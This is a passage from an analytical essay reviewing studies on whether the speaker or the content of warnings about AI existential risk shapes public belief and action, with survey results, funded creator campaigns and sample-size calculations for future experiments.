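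Kraus's objections show why the study can't separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the content. Each item had its own speaker, arguments, length and format, so any of these could explain why one did better than another. To test the effect of Hawking's reputation, the researchers would have needed to show everyone his words, attributed to him for some people and to somebody else for others.

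The study also had no control group that saw something unrelated. People who have just read about AI may give a higher estimate because they think the researchers expect it. One measure made this problem worse, because it counted everyone whose estimate rose as a success and everyone whose estimate fell as showing "no effect". Random changes of mind would produce some successes even if the videos did nothing.

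In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who came to hear Nate Soares speak at Harvard University. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterward.

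Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though 61% of them did not change their answer. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two gave a lower estimate and none gave a higher one.

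This suggests that unfamiliar arguments can change minds, but the study doesn't show whether Soares's manner helped. Nobody else gave the same talk, and the survey had no questions about whether he seemed honest, kind or competent. Newcomers may have found the arguments new, or they may have relied more on their impression of the speaker because they knew less about the subject. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the study had no comparison group. Soares also co-wrote the study, which is a reason for somebody else to repeat it.

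The rise of about six points is close to the rise in the Existential Risk Observatory's study, even though the speakers and audiences had little in common. But the two studies asked different questions, and neither can show how much of its rise came from the warning, so their similar results don't establish that the speaker hardly matters.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts. Three were passages by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, the technologist Bill Joy, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who describes a vivid scenario set in the near future. The fourth was a *WIRED* article that avoided the subject of existential risk. Random assignment allows a comparison of the passages' effects, but the passages differ in content as well as author. Russell's summarises technical fears, and Joy's is mainly about technologies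 other than AI. If Russell's readers became more worried, the reason might be the content of his passage rather than his standing among experts.

### Changing the subject instead of the speaker

Some of the largest message tests compare concerns about AI without attributing the messages to a particular speaker. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition.

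Of the six themes, jobs and children did best and existential risk did worst. Existential risk came last or second-last in most groups, although it came fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. Trippenbach and colleagues also varied the style of the messages, using emotional stories and appeals to consensus among others, and found that theme mattered more than style. A likeable speaker may therefore not be able to make up for an unappealing theme.

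The test measured what moves people to act, though, not what they believe. Someone may think AI could kill everyone and still see no point in signing a petition about it. The method also gives only relative scores, so even the weakest theme may persuade some people.

Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public to demand regulation, and two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who focus on AI safety. They argue from psychology that extinction is a poor theme, then present the test as confirmation. They admit that they have no direct evidence that people avoid the subject because it reminds them of death. But since they regard existential risk as real and serious, they had no obvious reason to want the extinction theme to come last.

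A British trial had a similar result. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, reports that the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults in March 2026 to read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. The index appears to set the strongest theme at 100, so a score of 14 doesn't mean 14% of people would act. In its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the group planned to vary the harm and did not mention varying the speaker.

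Warnings about existential risk can worry people even when they are a poor way to recruit campaigners. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which 10,800 people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks without making them less concerned about immediate harms. Readers can tell very little about anyone's warmth from a headline, so some of a warning's effect must come from what it claims.

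Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, took the speaker away altogether. In a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, they showed statements about AI by five well-known people without naming them. These are the national results:

| Author of the statement (not shown) | Main point | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Developers must cultivate moral judgement | 60% |
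| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against working people | 44% |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI will speed up scientific progress | 38% |
| David Sacks, investor and White House adviser | The US must remove red tape for AI companies | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

Agreement varied by 28 percentage points even though respondents didn't know who had made the statements. None of the statements was about catastrophe, and a call for moral judgement is easier to accept than praise for AI as the best thing civilisation has ever created. But the survey would have been a useful experiment if a second random group had seen the same statements with the names attached. The difference between the groups would have shown how much the Pope's name raises agreement and Altman's lowers it.

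### Paying online creators

Some organisations already act on the idea that it matters who gives the warning. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes AI safety groups that pay or train makers of popular online videos. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in California, supported about a dozen creators on the condition that 60% of what they made during the programme was about AI's effects on society. One had made videos about novels, and others had been climate activists.

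Who speaks has a large effect on how many people watch. ControlAI, a British non-profit, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026. One video that it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million.

View counts don't show whether people believed the warning, or even watched to the end. They also depend on presentation, even when the speaker and subject stay the same. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI risk, told an audience that one of his had flopped until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, after which it reached 10 million views.

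The closest evidence to a measured effect on belief comes from a PewDiePie video in the Existential Risk Observatory's study, but only 50 people saw it and there was no comparison group. Participants in that study generally found mainstream media more trustworthy than YouTube channels. Wilson reports that 79% of participants in a pilot experiment said about three minutes of educational material had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks. This result is self-reported and doesn't compare presenters.

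A creator might seem warmer than a scientist because viewers feel they know him after watching him for years. But viewers who learn that a campaign group paid for a video may suspect his motives, which might undo this advantage. Hank Green, one of the people behind SciShow, said that he personally leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. Such doubts might make a host's warning more credible to some viewers and lead others to wonder why he took the money. ControlAI could test this by showing random groups of viewers the same script, presented by Green or one of its own staff, with or without a notice that it had paid for the video.

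### How many people a test would need

An experiment that finds no difference between two speakers may simply have been too small. The number of people needed in each group depends on the size of the difference the researchers want to detect:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

d is the difference between the groups' averages, in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual rule that chance alone should produce a "significant" result only 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations therefore takes 2 × 7.85 ÷ 0.01, or about 1,570 people for each speaker.

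A difference of 0.1 is small but could matter. If 50% of the public believed a warning from one speaker, a difference of this size would mean that roughly 55% believed it from another, which is enough to decide many votes.

The same formula, turned round, gives the smallest difference that each experiment had an 80% chance of detecting:

| Comparison | People per group | Smallest detectable difference |
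|---|---|---|
| Two of the videos or articles that Otto describes | 50 | 0.56 |
| Scientists or news, one text at a time (Brodeur and colleagues) | About 430 | 0.19 |
| Human or AI author (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*) | About 500, if the groups were equal | 0.18 |
| Scientists or news, both texts combined | About 860 | 0.14 |
| A test for small differences | 1,570 | 0.10 |

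The figure for the human and AI labels is probably too pessimistic, because that experiment also measured people's opinions beforehand, which removes much of the variation unrelated to the speaker. If answers before and after the message correlate at 0.7, researchers need only about half as many people, or 800 per group.

The size of the difference is hard to predict. Students in Amsterdam rated a drug-industry scientist 1.62 points lower on morality than a university scientist, and in the study of 45 occupations, one standard deviation more morality went with 0.14 standard deviations more influence. If morality ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, and if the link is causal, changing a scientist's employer would change the scientist's influence by roughly 0.2 standard deviations. Brodeur and colleagues could barely have detected an effect of that size, and probably could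 not have detected an effect half as large.

Some questions need even more people. To show that two speakers differ by less than 0.1, rather than just fail to find a difference, a study needs about 1,710 people per speaker if the speakers are in fact equally persuasive. Testing whether a speaker's effect differs by 0.1 between liberals and conservatives takes about 6,300 people per speaker, even if the sample is split equally between the two groups. This comparison matters because the groups may react in opposite ways, as sympathetic and unsympathetic readers did to the vegan researcher, which would leave an average effect close to zero.

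A test with four speakers and a control group that reads nothing would need about 7,850 people, or about 4,000 if it measured their beliefs beforehand. This is feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800. Brodeur and colleagues paid participants $0.75 each. Paying 7,850 people at that rate would cost about $5,900, before the recruitment website's fees.

Researchers could run such an experiment with a real quotation. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, so researchers could show everyone that sentence and truthfully name a different signatory to each group. Real names would make the test more realistic, but Hinton and OpenAI's Altman differ in much more than warmth. Invented speakers would help researchers separate the causes. They could describe the same professor to every group and change only whether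 he owned shares in an AI company.

### The speaker or the content?

People who think that cold messengers weaken warnings can reply that nobody has properly tested their view. If people discount a warning because the speaker seems self-interested, an experiment needs a speaker who seems that way, such as an AI company employee. In a five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

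The opposing view is that people's reactions depend almost entirely on a warning's content and their existing worries. Its supporters can cite the findings that scientists were no more persuasive than the news, despite a 27-point advantage in trust, and that human experts were no more persuasive than AI. They can also cite the pandemic experiments in which greater trust in scientists did not make people more willing to protect themselves. Much of the public already thinks AI is dangerous, which may leave a speaker little to add. Many people also took Musk's warnings seriously without trusting him to manage the risk, so they evidently did not need a warm messenger.

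So far, experiments have found that the content of a message matters more than the speaker, but the comparison is not quite fair. Brodeur and colleagues changed nearly all of the text when they switched from good news to bad, and only a few words when they switched from scientists to journalists. With that design, content will seem to matter more even if the speaker matters a fair amount. A fairer experiment would use messages that differ modestly, such as a forecast with and without a real incident, and speakers who differ a great deal, such as a professor with no financial stake and a chief executive whose company is about to sell shares.
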